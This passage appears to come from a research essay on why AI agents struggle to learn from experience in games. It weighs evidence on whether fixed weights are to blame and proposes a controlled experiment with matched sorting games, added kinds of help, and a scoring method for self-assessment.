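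Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that three models didn't improve over 30 games of *Earthborne Rangers*, even though they could take notes. In OdysseyArena, most models gained little from extra steps after an early period of exploration. Sinha and colleagues also note that people usually get better at a task with practice, while the models they tested got worse as they went on.

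Many of the failures in games and fiction happened too soon for lasting learning to have helped. Claude forgot a character's age about 1,000 tokens after reading it. Vending-machine agents misread an email they had received a few days earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to recognise a full board in front of it. These models had the information they needed but didn't use it, so storing more information permanently would not have solved the problem.

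Lasting learning could also preserve mistakes. Agents that lost at Bolt Unscrew wrote summaries attributing their losses to missed clicks or missing screenshots. A model that updated its weights from those summaries would have learned to click more carefully but would still have filled the last hole. Before updating, it would need to identify the right lesson, which takes planning and self-assessment.

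GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is another reason for doubt, because its weights stayed fixed while it worked out each game. But those games are short, and lasting learning is likely to matter more in a months-long job. There, an agent has to learn hundreds of small facts about its employer and colleagues, and a summary has to leave most of them out.

In a direct test, an agent would play ten games, and researchers would then make three copies of it. One would keep the full record of the games in its context, another would keep only its notes, and researchers would train the third on the record. All three would then play ten new games with the same rules. If the trained copy did much better than the copy with the full record, fixed weights would be a serious handicap. If neither improved, the agent would probably be failing to learn the right lesson from its experience.

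### A test that changes one thing at a time

None of the experiments above varies both how familiar a task looks and what help the agent receives. A better design would use two games that look different but have the same rules. The first could be a common puzzle in which the player sorts coloured balls into tubes. The player can move only the top ball of a tube, and only into an empty tube or onto a ball of the same colour if there is room. In the new version, a clerk sorts sealed letters into trays under the same restrictions, with different commands and no mention of balls or tubes.

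Two such games match if every position and move in one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and matching moves from matching positions lead to matching positions. In symbols, f(T(s, a)) = T′(f(s), g(a)), where T and T′ give the result of a move in each game, f translates positions, and g translates moves. The two games then have the same shortest solutions and the same dead ends, so any difference in an agent's results must come from how the game looks or what the agent already knows about it.

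The agent would see the starting position as a plain list, which avoids most problems with reading grids or pictures. After that, it would learn only whether each move had worked. It wouldn't know the rules at first. Researchers would then add one kind of help at a time:

- **Rules:** a full statement of the legal moves and the goal, with no advice on strategy.
- **Plan:** a list of moves that wins from the starting position.
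- **Notes:** an accurate record, written by a program, of the current position and the result of every earlier move.
- **Lookahead:** a tool that shows the position after up to five proposed moves, without saying whether it is good or bad.

| Main cause | No help | Rules | Plan | Notes | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Much better with balls than letters | Difference shrinks | Difference disappears, then returns in the next game | Difference remains | Difference remains |
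| Weak planning | Poor in both, especially where dead ends are common | Little change | Large gain | Little change | Large gain |
| Failed state tracking or memory | Worse in both as games get longer | Little change | Gain fades in long games | Large gain | About the same gain as notes |
| Poor self-assessment | Keeps playing lost games or quits winnable ones | Little change | Gain, as fewer games reach a dead end | Little change | Some gain if the agent checks its moves |

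Notes and lookahead both give the agent an accurate position, so comparing them is the most important test for telling memory failures from planning failures. If the agent does just as well with either, it was probably losing track of the board. If lookahead helps much more, the agent was tracking the board but couldn't predict what its moves would do. Researchers could measure poor perception separately by repeating the test with pictures of the same positions.

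To measure self-assessment separately, researchers could copy the conversation after every 20 moves and ask the copy how likely it is that the game can still be won. Asking a copy avoids hinting to the agent that it might be stuck. A solver would determine whether each position is winnable, and the error would be the average of (p − w)², where p is the copy's estimate and w is 1 if the position is winnable and 0 if it isn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so useful estimates would have to score lower.

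A small research group could afford the experiment if the games were short. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 games in each condition. With two versions of the game and five conditions (no help and the four kinds of help), they would need about 930 games per model.
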